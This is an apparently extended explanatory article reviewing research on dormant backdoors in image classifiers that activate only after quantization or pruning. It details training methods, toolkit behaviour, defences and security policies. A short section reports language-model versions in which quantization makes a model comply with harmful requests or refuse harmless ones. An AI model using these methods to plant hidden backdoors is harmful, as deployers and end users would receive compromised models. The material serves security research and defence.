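At 4 bits, the backdoor activated in all eight of Hong's cases. Coarser rounding changes the weights more, which makes it easier to train a model whose behavior changes when it is quantized. The 4-bit backdoor also needed less emphasis during training. When Hong and colleagues cut the coefficient of the backdoor penalty to a tenth of its value, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 dropped from 99.2% to 85.9% at 8 bits but stayed at 100% at 4 bits.

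However, some of the 4-bit models would be too inaccurate to deploy. On Tiny ImageNet, an untouched MobileNetV2 drops from 42.4% to 2.0% clean accuracy at 4 bits. The backdoored one does better but reaches only 14.8%, so its attack success rate of 97.1% has little practical meaning.

### Comparison with ordinary backdoors

Without joint training, quantization does not seem to produce a similar gap in backdoored or unusual networks. The experiments with random noise and ordinary backdoors described earlier showed only modest changes. Hong and colleagues also trained an ordinary backdoor into each network in the table, with the white square on a fifth of the training images. These backdoors all had success rates above 96% at full precision, and quantization to 8 bits changed those rates by less than 2 points in all eight cases.

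Quantizing to 4 bits made several ordinary backdoors much less effective. In ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 4.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Hong and colleagues write that ordinary backdoors work consistently before and after quantization, but their figures support this only at 8 bits. The results for the jointly trained models are more striking in comparison, because 4-bit quantization activated their dormant backdoors while damaging ordinary ones in the same kinds of network.

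Evans and Tanner ran a similar comparison when they replicated Hong's attack. Their control network, whose backdoor was active from the start, had an attack success rate of 94.9% at full precision and stayed above 90% at 8 bits. The jointly trained network reached a similar rate only after quantization. Both networks were about 83% accurate on ordinary images at full precision.

General fragility doesn't explain the effect either. Hong and colleagues trained an AlexNet to be more sensitive to any small weight change by increasing the second derivatives of its loss. At 8 bits, its clean accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.4%. When they instead used joint training to make quantization damage an AlexNet, its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 22.3%. This experiment tested accuracy and not a backdoor, but it fits the earlier arithmetic. An attacker needs a network sensitive to the particular errors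 that rounding causes.

### Failed runs and second attempts

Tian and colleagues used PyTorch's own 8-bit conversion tool for ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. Their deployer quantized every layer and calibrated the model with 1,000 random training images. For each combination of network and dataset they trained the stealthier version ten times, choosing a different target class each time:

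| Dataset and network | Accuracy on triggered images, 32 bits (mean) | Attack success rate, 8 bits (mean ± standard deviation) | Attack success rate, 8 bits (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.1% | 89.7 ± 29.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.7% | 88.4 ± 27.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 90.8% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.3% | 87.3 ± 17.7% | 97.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9% |
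| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.8% | 82.7 ± 26.9% | 99.7% |

The first column of figures shows how well the backdoor was hidden. On average, the white square lowered the accuracy of the released models by at most 1.5 points. The other two columns exclude the target class, so their figures don't start from a baseline of 10%.

The large standard deviations come from a few bad runs. VGG-16's figures on CIFAR-10 almost exactly match nine runs at 99.7% and one at zero. ResNet-18's are consistent with nine runs averaging about 98% and one at about 5%. For MobileNet on GTSRB, more than one run must have gone badly, because the ten runs fell a total of 173 points short of a perfect score and a single run can lose at most 100.

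An attacker can run the deployer's public conversion tool on each finished model, test the converted version with the white square, and release only a model that works. If one run in ten fails by chance, two independent runs will both fail only 1% of the time. Tian and colleagues say that an attacker may need to repeat the training and pick the better models. For an attacker who can do this, the median is a better guide to the danger than the mean. Repeating the training isn't expensive at this scale, since Hong and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one machine with four consumer graphics cards.

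Retrying may not always help, though. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so each of the ten runs targeted a different one. The single bad run may therefore have been due to a difficult target class rather than bad luck, and an attacker who needs that label could fail again with the same settings. The published averages don't show which explanation is correct.

The plain version of the attack had a mean success rate between 96.6% and 100% over five runs for each combination, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 points. The unreliability in the table therefore seems to come largely from the added requirement that the released model imitate a clean one. Ma and colleagues still regard joint training as unstable, which is one reason they developed two-stage training.

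### Training without the full-precision penalties

Tian and colleagues also tested training only the quantized copy, without the full-precision part of the loss. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and examined the released models with Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a scanner trained on thousands of clean and backdoored reference models to give any new model a suspicion score.

They measured the scanner's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 when training used only the quantized copy's penalties and 0.77 when it used the full loss of the stealthier version.

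The result makes sense because the two versions have nearly identical weights. If nothing in the loss penalizes the full-precision model for responding to the square, it will probably acquire the backdoor too, which leaves something close to an ordinary backdoor.

This comparison changes two things at once, since the stealthier version also imitates a clean model. But the plain version, which has the full-precision penalties without the imitation, had an AUC of 0.74 in the same setting, so the penalties seem to account for most of the difference. The full loss made these models harder to detect but not undetectable, since even 0.77 is well above guessing. These results come from small numbers of models.

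### A third study and independent re-runs

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University named their attack QUASI, short for "quantization-specific backdoor attack". They report a success rate of nearly 100% on the quantized model.

They also point out that the supplier can plausibly blame quantization for the fault. If a customer notices that a quantized model misbehaves and tests the supplier's original, the original will classify the same triggered pictures correctly.

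*Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes Pan's attack and the others from 2021 as variants of one general loss with the same four penalties that Tian's group used. Li and colleagues reran the other two groups' attacks but could not test Pan's because its code was not public, so Pan's figure of nearly 100% has less support than the other groups' results.

They used ResNet-18 with the original settings, trained each model at least three times, and left out the target class. At 8 bits on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 99.9% for Tian's attack and 99.2% for Hong's. Both attacks also exceeded 99% on Tiny ImageNet. Tian's group had not tried their attack at 4 bits, where it reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

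The quantized CIFAR-10 model from Tian's attack had a clean accuracy of only 88.6% at 8 bits, a less favourable result for the attacker than the 92% or more reported in the original experiments. Li and colleagues were studying a defence, so their main results cover only quantized models. These results confirm that the backdoors activate, but they do not provide a second test of how well the backdoors stay hidden before quantization.

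### Small pictures and full control of training

All these networks classify very small images. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and Tian and colleagues shrank the GTSRB traffic signs to the same size. Hong's trigger is always a pure white square in the same corner, covering 16 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels. A sticker on a real sign would vary in size, angle and brightness between photographs, and neither group tested whether a network could recognise it under all these conditions after quantization while not responding to it before.

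Tiny ImageNet is harder, but Hong's untouched networks classify only 41% to 58% of its images correctly, well below what most products would need. Neither group used the full ImageNet collection, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. A bigger network gives the attacker more rounding errors to arrange, but a harder dataset demands more of the same weights, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger. Each training step would also take more computation, because Tian's loss requires running two sets of pictures through two versions of the network.

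The attacker in these experiments also has large advantages. Hong's attacker knows the training data, the network and the loss, and quantizes with the same code as the victim. Tian and colleagues point out that this code skips the usual search for activation ranges on a calibration set, which makes the attack easier. Their own attacker targets the standard PyTorch tool but knows in advance which version of it the deployer will use.

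Later work, such as *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), still assumes that the attacker has full control over training and none over the deployer's quantization software. This is realistic for a dishonest supplier, but it excludes someone who can only slip altered pictures into another company's training data, which can be enough to plant an ordinary backdoor. Such a person can't carry out joint training, because it needs a quantized copy of the model and extra penalties at every step. All of these experiments assume that the attacker runs the training, except for a federated-learning test by Hong and colleagues in which a few of many participants were malicious.

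## Tests on the toolkits used for phones and edge devices

A dormant backdoor is a practical danger only if the software that deployers use can activate it. Hong and colleagues quantized models with their own code. Tian and colleagues used the converter in PyTorch Mobile, a toolkit for phones that was still in beta. Ma and colleagues mainly tested TensorFlow Lite, which they considered the only quantization toolkit ready for products at the time. It had reached more than 4 billion mobile devices by 2020.

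In Ma and colleagues' tests, the deployer uses the standard TensorFlow Lite converter to convert both weights and activations to 8-bit integers. They chose this setting because it saves the most memory, runs fastest and suits microcontrollers that lack floating-point hardware.

### Planting the backdoor, then hiding it

Two-stage training starts with an ordinary backdoor. Ma and colleagues found that altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images was enough to plant one. Both the resulting full-precision model and its 8-bit copy respond to the square. The attacker wants this behavior in the copy, but a tester could find the backdoor in the full-precision model.

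In the second stage, the trainer teaches the full-precision model to ignore the square by including training images that have the square but keep their correct labels. On its own, this would remove the backdoor from both the full-precision and quantized versions. To keep it in the quantized version, the trainer fixes every scale factor and lets each weight move only within its rounding cell.

This keeps the quantized model unchanged because the converter stores only each layer's scale factor and the integer that each weight rounds to. In the earlier example layer, the second stage could change the weight of 0.534 to 0.526, and the converter would still store it as 53.

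The first stage produces the results in the "after compression" column of the stop-sign table. The second stage then corrects the "before compression" results without changing the "after compression" ones.

The loss in the second stage is

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x_tr), y) + λ × [mean of (q − q₀)² + (s − s₀)²]

Here q₀ and s₀ are a weight's integer and its layer's scale factor at the end of the first stage, q and s are their current values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms train the full-precision model to give the correct label with or without the square. The part in brackets penalises changes to the quantized model.

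A penalty discourages changes but doesn't prevent them, so Ma and colleagues added hard limits. After each training step, the software moves any weight that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range. This technique, projected gradient descent, is better known from research on adversarial examples, where it keeps changes to a picture too small for people to notice. The limit has to apply to each weight separately, because if it applied only to the total movement of all the weights, a single weight could move far enough to cross into another cell.

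Ma and colleagues tested the limits with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tracking the quantized model's attack success rate while the full-precision model unlearned the backdoor. The rate stayed close to 100% with both limits in place, but fell as training went on in every other case. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, but without the limits these changes add up until many weights have crossed into neighbouring cells.

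The guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds because Ma and colleagues centre each weight's permitted range on its value at the end of the first stage, which may not be the centre of its rounding cell. For example, a weight of 0.534 can move between 0.529 and 0.539, but anything above 0.535 rounds to 54 instead of 53. They describe the limit as exact in the ideal case, where each weight starts close to a value the quantized format can represent. In other cases, the penalty has to discourage the changes in rounding that the limit still allows. The limits also don't cover biases (the constants each layer adds to its signals) or activation ranges, which depend on the deployer's calibration set.

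Even so, the second stage is easier than joint training, which has to make two versions of a network behave differently while both are changing. In the second stage, one version barely changes. The penalties on the full-precision model's outputs also involve no rounding, so the software can compute their gradients accurately. Errors from the straight-through estimator, which may have spoiled some of Tian's runs, should therefore matter much less.

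### Running integer arithmetic on a PC

Ma and colleagues needed to check the quantized model's answers during training, but their first attempts were far too slow. A model converted by TensorFlow Lite took about 6 seconds to classify one image on their PC. At that rate, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would have taken about 83 hours, and the full training of 100 passes almost a year. They attribute this to the PC's processor, which they say doesn't directly support the integer-only arithmetic that TensorFlow Lite uses, so the same model isn't necessarily slow on a microcontroller.

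They therefore built an emulator that applies TensorFlow Lite's rounding but stores the results as floating-point numbers, so an input of 5.3 that rounds to 5 is stored as 5.0. A 32-bit float can represent every 8-bit integer exactly, so storing them this way loses no information, and an ordinary graphics card can process the numbers quickly. With the emulator, one pass took about 2 minutes, which cuts the time for 100 passes to a little over three hours.

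The difficulty of the attack depends partly on building the emulator, which requires detailed knowledge of how the toolkit rounds numbers. But TensorFlow Lite is open source, and someone only has to do the work once. After that, the attack needs no special hardware. Ma and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

### Results with the TensorFlow Lite converter

In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 each on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The input trigger was a square 6 pixels wide in the bottom right corner.

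| Dataset and network | Attack success rate, 32 bits | Attack success rate, 8 bits | Clean accuracy, 32 bits | Clean accuracy, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 1.04% | 99.26% | 99.27% | 99.55% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 100.00% | 99.41% | 99.65% |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.22% | 99.96% | 99.50% | 99.68% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.81% | 99.35% | 92.39% | 92.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63% | 99.71% | 93.93% | 93.47% |
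| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.50% | 99.78% | 94.23% | 93.80% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.41% | 98.79% | 98.65% | 98.85% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.25% | 99.84% | 98.67% | 98.68% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 0.27% | 99.52% | 98.65% | 99.11% |

The backdoor activated in all nine cases, including VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where Hong's attack had failed at 8 bits. Ma and colleagues report that ten repetitions gave nearly identical results. The attack also worked with other TensorFlow Lite settings and with PyTorch Mobile.

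The second stage barely lowered the attack success rates of the quantized models. At the end of the first stage, the full-precision models had rates between 99.78% and 100%, and their quantized copies had nearly the same. After the second stage, the lowest rate among the quantized models was 98.79%. These small losses are about what one would expect from limits that keep the quantized model almost, but not exactly, unchanged.

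Ma and colleagues attribute the low attack success rates at full precision to ordinary classification errors. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results, as calculated earlier, but fits MNIST and GTSRB less well. VGG-16 misclassifies 0.73% of ordinary MNIST images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would get about 0.08% of the images, but the measured attack success rate with the square was 1.04%. The rates on GTSRB are also several times higher than evenly spread errors would produce.

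This may be a faint trace of the backdoor, or it may be harmless, because errors rarely spread evenly and the square hides part of the picture. Testing an untouched network on the same images with the square added would help tell which, but Ma and colleagues don't report that result. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because a tester who happened to try the right square would still see the attacker's label on at most about one image in a hundred.

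When Ma and colleagues quantized nine untouched networks, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. In the nine backdoored networks, it changed by up to 0.46 points, and in six of them it rose. This is probably a side effect of the method. The quantized model keeps the weights from the first stage, while the full-precision model has gone through another round of training, so the two are no longer close versions of the same network. A deployer would be unlikely to notice the change, since 0.46 points is only 46 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and few people would investigate a slight improvement.

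These tests cover the converter but not the devices. Ma and colleagues worked on a PC, and according to Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, some hardware may give slightly different results from the standard. The converter rounds the weights before a phone runs the model, so small differences in the phone's arithmetic probably wouldn't deactivate the backdoor.

### The dispute over joint training

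Before developing two-stage training, Ma and colleagues tried joint training with four equally weighted penalties, much like the loss Tian and colleagues used. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After about 50 passes through the data, the quantized copy began to respond to the square, but its clean accuracy got worse, and both measures then fluctuated severely. They couldn't find a stopping point at which both were high. They attribute this to a conflict between the penalties applied to the two versions of the model.

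They see the same weakness in the other attacks from 2021, citing the wide spread in Tian's results and Hong's failure with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They also cite a rate of 82.0% from Pan's results for a smaller VGG network on DermaMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion images, which is well below the nearly 100% that Pan and colleagues report for their attack.

The failed attempt is consistent with Tian's finding that the attack on this network did far worse when training rounded every layer instead of only part of the network. Joint training seems fragile when it simulates the whole conversion, and Ma and colleagues may not have tried simulating only part of it.

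The criticism is too strong if applied to joint training in general, though. Tian's median success rates were all 97.9% or higher, so a typical run did about as well as Ma's. Only the stealthier version of the attack had low averages.

Ma and colleagues conclude that Hong's and Pan's attacks must be unstable because their losses resemble Tian's, but they didn't measure the attacks' stability. Hong's attack on ResNet-18 still worked when Li and colleagues repeated it.

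The advantage of two-stage training is reliability. An attacker who can train ten models and discard the failures gains little from it. It helps more if the attacker needs one particular label that joint training handles badly, or has to deliver a model to a client by a deadline. The results mean that the failures of joint training offer defenders little protection.

### Google's reply

Google's TensorFlow Lite team accepted that no change to the toolkit would prevent the attack. Ma and colleagues also informed Facebook's PyTorch team but don't report a reply.

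Google's reply is consistent with the arithmetic, because the converter rounds each number correctly and so has no bug to fix. If Google changed the rounding boundaries, an attacker could download the new converter and train a model to suit it.

The reply concerns the toolkit's rounding, and deployers can still protect themselves. They can scan the converted model, or disturb the weights slightly before converting them. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise. A toolkit could offer such a step as an option, although this would add a defence to quantization rather than correct it.

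### The toolkits in 2026

Neither toolkit is still current under its old name. Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in September 2024 (9to5Google, *Google renames TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT, TensorFlow brand remains*, 2024). Wang, Parikh and colleagues explain in *LiteRT* (2026) that the newer toolkit runs models faster on graphics chips and AI accelerators but keeps the old .tflite file format. It also converts PyTorch models in a single step, so a supplier who works in PyTorch can now provide models to deployers who use Google's toolkit.

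Google's specification for 8-bit numbers uses the same rounding formula that Ma and colleagues exploited, with the zero point for weights fixed at 0. In convolutional layers, which make up most of an image network, each filter has its own scale factor. A trainer planting a backdoor therefore has more scale factors to hold fixed, about 4,800 in a standard ResNet-18. This adds little difficulty, because the trainer only has to keep the largest weight in each filter unchanged.

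LiteRT doesn't quantize by default. According to Google's *Post-training quantization*, a plain conversion produces a floating-point model, so a dormant backdoor should stay dormant. One extra setting converts the weights to 8 bits. Converting the activations to fixed 8-bit ranges as well requires a calibration set, for which the guide suggests about 100 to 500 samples. So the deployer has to choose the step that activates the backdoor, but it takes only a line or two of code and makes the model four times smaller.

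The guide recommends converting to a floating-point model first, partly because this helps with finding faults later. If the quantized model gives unexpected results and the floating-point model is accurate, developers can narrow the problem down to quantization errors. This advice is sensible for models without a backdoor, but a dormant backdoor produces the same symptoms. A developer who noticed a misread stop sign and followed the guide would probably blame ordinary rounding, the excuse Pan and colleagues expected a dishonest supplier to use. The guide also says it is important to check the quantized model's accuracy, but the table above shows that this check wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

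A notice in the documentation for *torch.utils.mobile_optimizer* says that PyTorch Mobile is no longer actively supported and directs users to ExecuTorch. PyTorch released ExecuTorch 1.0 in October 2025 (*Introducing ExecuTorch 1.0*, 2025), and the toolkit is now part of PyTorch's core project. Nachin, Desai and colleagues (*ExecuTorch*, 2026) report that the toolkit runs billions of predictions a day in Meta's products, including phone apps and Ray-Ban smart glasses.

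ExecuTorch has no single default quantization format. Developers choose a quantizer to match their hardware, and the supported formats vary by hardware. For phone processors, PyTorch's *Quantization* describes using 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, with sample inputs to calibrate the activations. An attacker has to guess which format the deployer will pick, but 8-bit weights and activations are a reasonable guess for an image classifier on an ordinary phone.

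Quantized models could be easier for defenders to check now than in 2021. A .tflite file is hard to scan, but in ExecuTorch the quantized model is still a regular PyTorch model until the developer exports it, and the documentation suggests checking its accuracy with standard PyTorch tools. Before exporting, a developer could also run the white-square test or try a scanner, although scanners designed for 32-bit models might still need adapting.

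Nachin and colleagues say that a model will behave almost exactly the same in PyTorch as on the device. This also helps attackers, who could test the quantized model on an ordinary computer without building an emulator.

Figures such as 4 billion devices or billions of daily predictions show how widely these toolkits run, but not how many deployers quantize models from suppliers they have no reason to trust. A company like Meta can train its own models, and the attacker would then have to be an insider. Small developers who download a finished classifier and convert it themselves are the most exposed. Ma and colleagues showed that a converter in wide commercial use activates the backdoor, but they trained all their test models themselves, so their results don't show how often anyone attempts this against a real product.

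### What the security guidance covers

The toolkits' developers warn about untrusted models, but mainly because of dangers other than dormant backdoors. According to TensorFlow's security policy, using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. A model file can contain instructions that read or write files on the computer, so TensorFlow's developers recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. They also say there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models.

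A sandbox doesn't help against a backdoor in a classifier. The backdoored model gives a wrong label without touching any files or opening any connections, and the sandbox has to let labels out for the product to work.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in Debian's copy of version 2.6.0, gives similar advice and comes a little closer to the problem by treating models trained on data from unknown sources as untrusted and referring readers to two papers on data poisoning. It also recommends file formats that hold only weights, which prevent a model from running hidden code on loading. A dormant backdoor would survive in such a file because it consists entirely of weights.

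Neither policy counts harm from untrusted models as a vulnerability. TensorFlow's policy applies to the TensorFlow organisation's repositories, and Google develops LiteRT in a separate organisation. But the reasoning matches the reply that Ma and colleagues received, that users are responsible for choosing a trustworthy supplier.

An audit of ExecuTorch led to the same advice for a different reason. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) examined the toolkit for the security firm Trail of Bits in a month-long review early that year. Their report, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, lists 42 flaws, eight of them of high severity. Most let a malformed file crash the program or corrupt its memory, and in the worst cases an attacker might be able to run code on the device. The report recommends that developers not use ExecuTorch to load models from untrusted sources until its checks on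 incoming files improve.

Fixing all 42 flaws would not stop a dormant backdoor, because the backdoor arrives in a well-formed model. The audit concentrated on the software that loads and runs models on the device, and the export process, where quantization takes place, was not a primary focus. Developers could also misread the recommendation. The deployer has just created the file that ExecuTorch loads on the phone, so the file may seem to come from a trusted source even when its weights came from a stranger.

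### Language models

Researchers have since extended the idea to language models. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) credits the first demonstration to Egashira and colleagues in 2024. These attacks need no input trigger, because quantization alone changes how the model responds to ordinary requests. The quantized model may insert the attacker's chosen content into its answers, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with none of the harmful requests at full precision and 82% of them after quantization. Three of the four attacks they tested use projected gradient descent, the technique that Ma and colleagues used to keep the quantized model unchanged.

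## Experiments with pruning and weight clustering

A trainer who wants pruning to activate a backdoor has to predict which weights the deployer's tool will delete. Some tools follow a fixed rule, so the trainer can work out exactly which weights will be deleted. Others set the amount to cut from each layer based on the finished model, which is harder to predict. Tian and colleagues targeted a tool of this second kind in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*.

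### Predicting an automatic pruning tool

Layers differ in how much pruning they tolerate, so a good pruning tool sets a different rate for each one. Finding these rates by hand is slow, so Tian and colleagues assume that the deployer uses an automatic tool, which needs only the model, some sample images and a target such as an overall pruning rate. They chose one from NNI, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft. The tool searches for layer rates by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as the search goes on. Within each layer, it removes the filters with the smallest weights.

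This makes joint training circular. Each step needs a pruned copy of the network, and making that copy requires the layer rates, but the tool sets those rates by examining the finished model. Running the tool at every step would be too slow, because each run takes tens of seconds. With batches of 100 images, one pass through CIFAR-10's training set has 500 steps, so runs of 20 seconds would add almost three hours to every pass.

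Tian and colleagues get around this by guessing the rates and correcting the guess if necessary:

1. The trainer trains a clean network of the same kind and runs the tool on it at the expected overall rate.
2. The trainer keeps the resulting layer rates fixed during joint training, so making the pruned copy takes almost no time.
3. The trainer runs the tool on the finished model. If its layer rates are very different from the predicted ones, the trainer repeats the second step with the new rates.

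The predicted and actual rates are not guaranteed to ever match, but the first prediction was usually close enough. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the plain version of the attack, where the first prediction gave an average attack success rate of only 73.1%. Repeating the prediction raised the success rate to 98.2%.

The trainer also has to know the overall rate. Tian and colleagues point out that the trainer can sometimes infer it from the deployer's hardware. Some processors have a protected memory area for sensitive programs, and a deployer who wants to run a model there has to shrink it to fit. Their example is Intel's SGX, which has a limit of 128 megabytes.

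### Results when the trainer knows the rate

Tian and colleagues tested overall pruning rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They report that the results were similar and give detailed figures for 0.3. These are averages over five models with different target classes, all trained with the stealthier version of the attack, in which the released model imitates a clean one:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on triggered images, released model | Clean accuracy, released model | Clean accuracy, pruned | Attack success rate, pruned (mean ± standard deviation) |
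|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.7% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 89.5 ± 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 96.8 ± 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 91.3% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 91.0 ± 8.9% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 92.8 ± 6.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 99.4 ± 0.3% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 98.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 99.2 ± 0.2% |

The backdoors were well hidden before pruning, since the white square lowered the released models' accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

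Pruning lowered clean accuracy more than quantization did. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruning lowered it by almost 4 points. Tian and colleagues consider this loss normal for compression. They don't compare it with the loss in a network without the backdoor pruned at the same rate, so we can't tell how much of it comes from the backdoor. A deployer who expects pruning to lower accuracy by a few points would probably accept the loss whatever its cause.

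The attack was also more consistent than with quantization, where a few runs failed almost completely. With five runs and a standard deviation of at most 8.9 points, no single run in the table can have fallen below about 70%. This supports the argument that pruning leaves an attacker more room than 8-bit rounding does. However, the quantization experiments covered all ten CIFAR-10 labels and these covered only five, so they may have missed a particularly difficult label.

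Imitating a clean model made the attack less reliable with quantization but often helped with pruning. When the trainer used only the first guess at the layer rates, the stealthier version had a higher average success rate than the plain one in four of the six cases. One possible reason is that the guess comes from a clean network, so it may be more accurate if the tool sets similar layer rates for a released model that resembles one. Tian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

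### Results for a range of rates

A trainer who doesn't know the overall rate can prepare for a range of rates. Tian and colleagues ran the tool on a clean network at overall rates of 0.3 and 0.5, which gave two rates for each layer. If the tool removed, for example, 20% of one layer's filters in the first run and 45% in the second, they prepared for any rate between the two in that layer. Each training step then used three copies pruned at the bottom of the range, the top and a random point in between, and averaged their penalties in the loss.

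The attack success rate stayed above 89% for pruning rates from 0.3 to 0.5, except for VGG-16 on GTSRB, where it was 65% at a rate of 0.3, which changes the model least. The backdoors often worked outside this range too, though less reliably.

Models trained only for a rate of 0.3 worked well at that rate, but in many cases the attack success rate dropped quickly at others. Training for a range of rates makes each step slower, because it runs three pruned copies instead of one, but the attacker then needs to know only roughly what rate the deployer will use. The attacker in these experiments still knows which tool the deployer will use and how it ranks filters.

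### The assumption about fine-tuning

All of these results assume that the deployer doesn't fine-tune the model (train it further) while pruning it. Automatic tools often fine-tune with the original training data, because this recovers lost accuracy and so allows heavier pruning. Fine-tuning could also weaken the backdoor, or change the weights enough to make the trainer's predictions wrong.

Tian and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that suppliers often keep their training data private, so a deployer may receive only a small sample of images, enough to guide the pruning tool but not to retrain the network. They also note that NNI includes two automatic tools adapted to work without fine-tuning. The assumption is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished classifier and wants to shrink it with little effort, but less so for a company with its own labelled photographs. Tian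 and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not survive changes the deployer makes before compression.

### Removing individual weights

Evans and Tanner repeated the pruning attack with a simpler method in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. Their deployer sets the smallest individual weights to zero instead of removing whole filters. They trained each network to activate its backdoor at pruning rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. The average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

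| Network | Before pruning | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.8% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.3% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 12.1% | 41.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| VGG-16 | 12.2% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

The backdoors were mostly but not completely dormant before pruning, judged against the usual CIFAR-10 baseline of about 10%. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.3 points, even at a rate of 50%.

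ResNet-18's average of 41.3% at the 10% rate is misleading. The standard deviation was 49.3 points, which means pruning activated the backdoor almost fully in some runs and hardly at all in others. At the 20% rate, pruning activated it reliably.

MobileNetV2 needed much heavier pruning than the other networks to activate its backdoor, although its training included copies pruned at 10% and 20%. Evans and Tanner attribute this to the network's design. Its blocks expand their signals into many channels before reducing them again, and the expansion produces many small weights. Light pruning removes these first and leaves the important paths intact. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the design. MobileNetV2 also needed a pruning rate of 50% on Tiny ImageNet, where its backdoor wasn't fully dormant. Before pruning, the released model gave the attacker's label to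 27.0% of images with the square. On that dataset, the other three networks had attack success rates below 1% before pruning and above 85% at a pruning rate of 10%.

These results suggest that pruning is not always easier to exploit than quantization, and that the difference depends on the network and the pruning rate. In the same study, 8-bit quantization failed to activate the backdoor in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, while removing a tenth of the weights activated it. In MobileNetV2, 8-bit quantization activated the backdoor, but removing a fifth of the weights did not.

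Evans and Tanner also trained control networks with backdoors that were active from the start. The attack success rates for these networks stayed above 94% at every pruning rate, so pruning alone did not remove an ordinary backdoor or cause the sharp change shown in the table.

### A fixed rule for which weights to keep

Deleting individual weights can make a network faster if the deletions follow a regular pattern. Nvidia's 2:4 sparsity divides each row of weights into groups of four and keeps two from each group. Because every group keeps the same number of weights, the chip can skip the deleted ones efficiently. Nvidia's chips have supported this pattern since the A100, and it can make a network up to twice as fast with little loss of accuracy.

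In *Silent Until Sparse* (posted September 2025, revised February 2026), Guo, Brau and colleagues designed a dormant backdoor for pruning that keeps two weights in every group of four. The usual rule keeps the two with the largest absolute values. From a group of 0.5, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.3, for example, it keeps 0.5 and −0.3.

A rule like this is much easier to anticipate than an automatic pruning tool. The pruning rate is always one half in every layer, so the trainer doesn't have to guess it. The choice of which weights to delete in each group depends only on the group's four weights, not on sample images. The trainer can therefore decide at the start which weights the deployer will delete and then make sure the finished model leads to that choice.

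The training has two phases and resembles the two-stage method that Ma and colleagues used for quantization. In the first phase, the trainer marks two weights in each group to keep and trains an ordinary backdoor into the pruned network. In the second phase, the trainer freezes those weights and adjusts only the ones that the deployer will delete, until the trigger no longer affects the released model. The first phase uses two of the four penalties from joint training, and the second uses the other two.

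Throughout the second phase, no weight marked for deletion may become larger in absolute value than the weights marked to keep in its group. Otherwise the deployer's tool would keep the wrong weight.

Suppose a group of four weights connects the trigger to the attacker's label, and pruning keeps two of them, 0.5 and 0.3. If every weight in the group receives an input of 1, these two add 0.8 to that label's score. The trainer can hide the backdoor by setting the other two weights to −0.29 each, which lowers the total to 0.22. The deployer's tool deletes those two because they have the smallest magnitudes in the group, and the total returns to 0.8.

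In this group, the trainer can set the two weights that pruning deletes to any value between −0.3 and 0.3, which allows far more freedom than an 8-bit rounding cell does.

Guo and colleagues describe activation as formally guaranteed. Their proof shows that the deployer's tool will delete exactly the weights that the trainer expected. The deployer therefore gets back the network from the first phase, whose backdoor the trainer has already tested. The proof doesn't establish that the second phase hides the backdoor, which has to be tested by experiment.

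### When the tool reorders the weights

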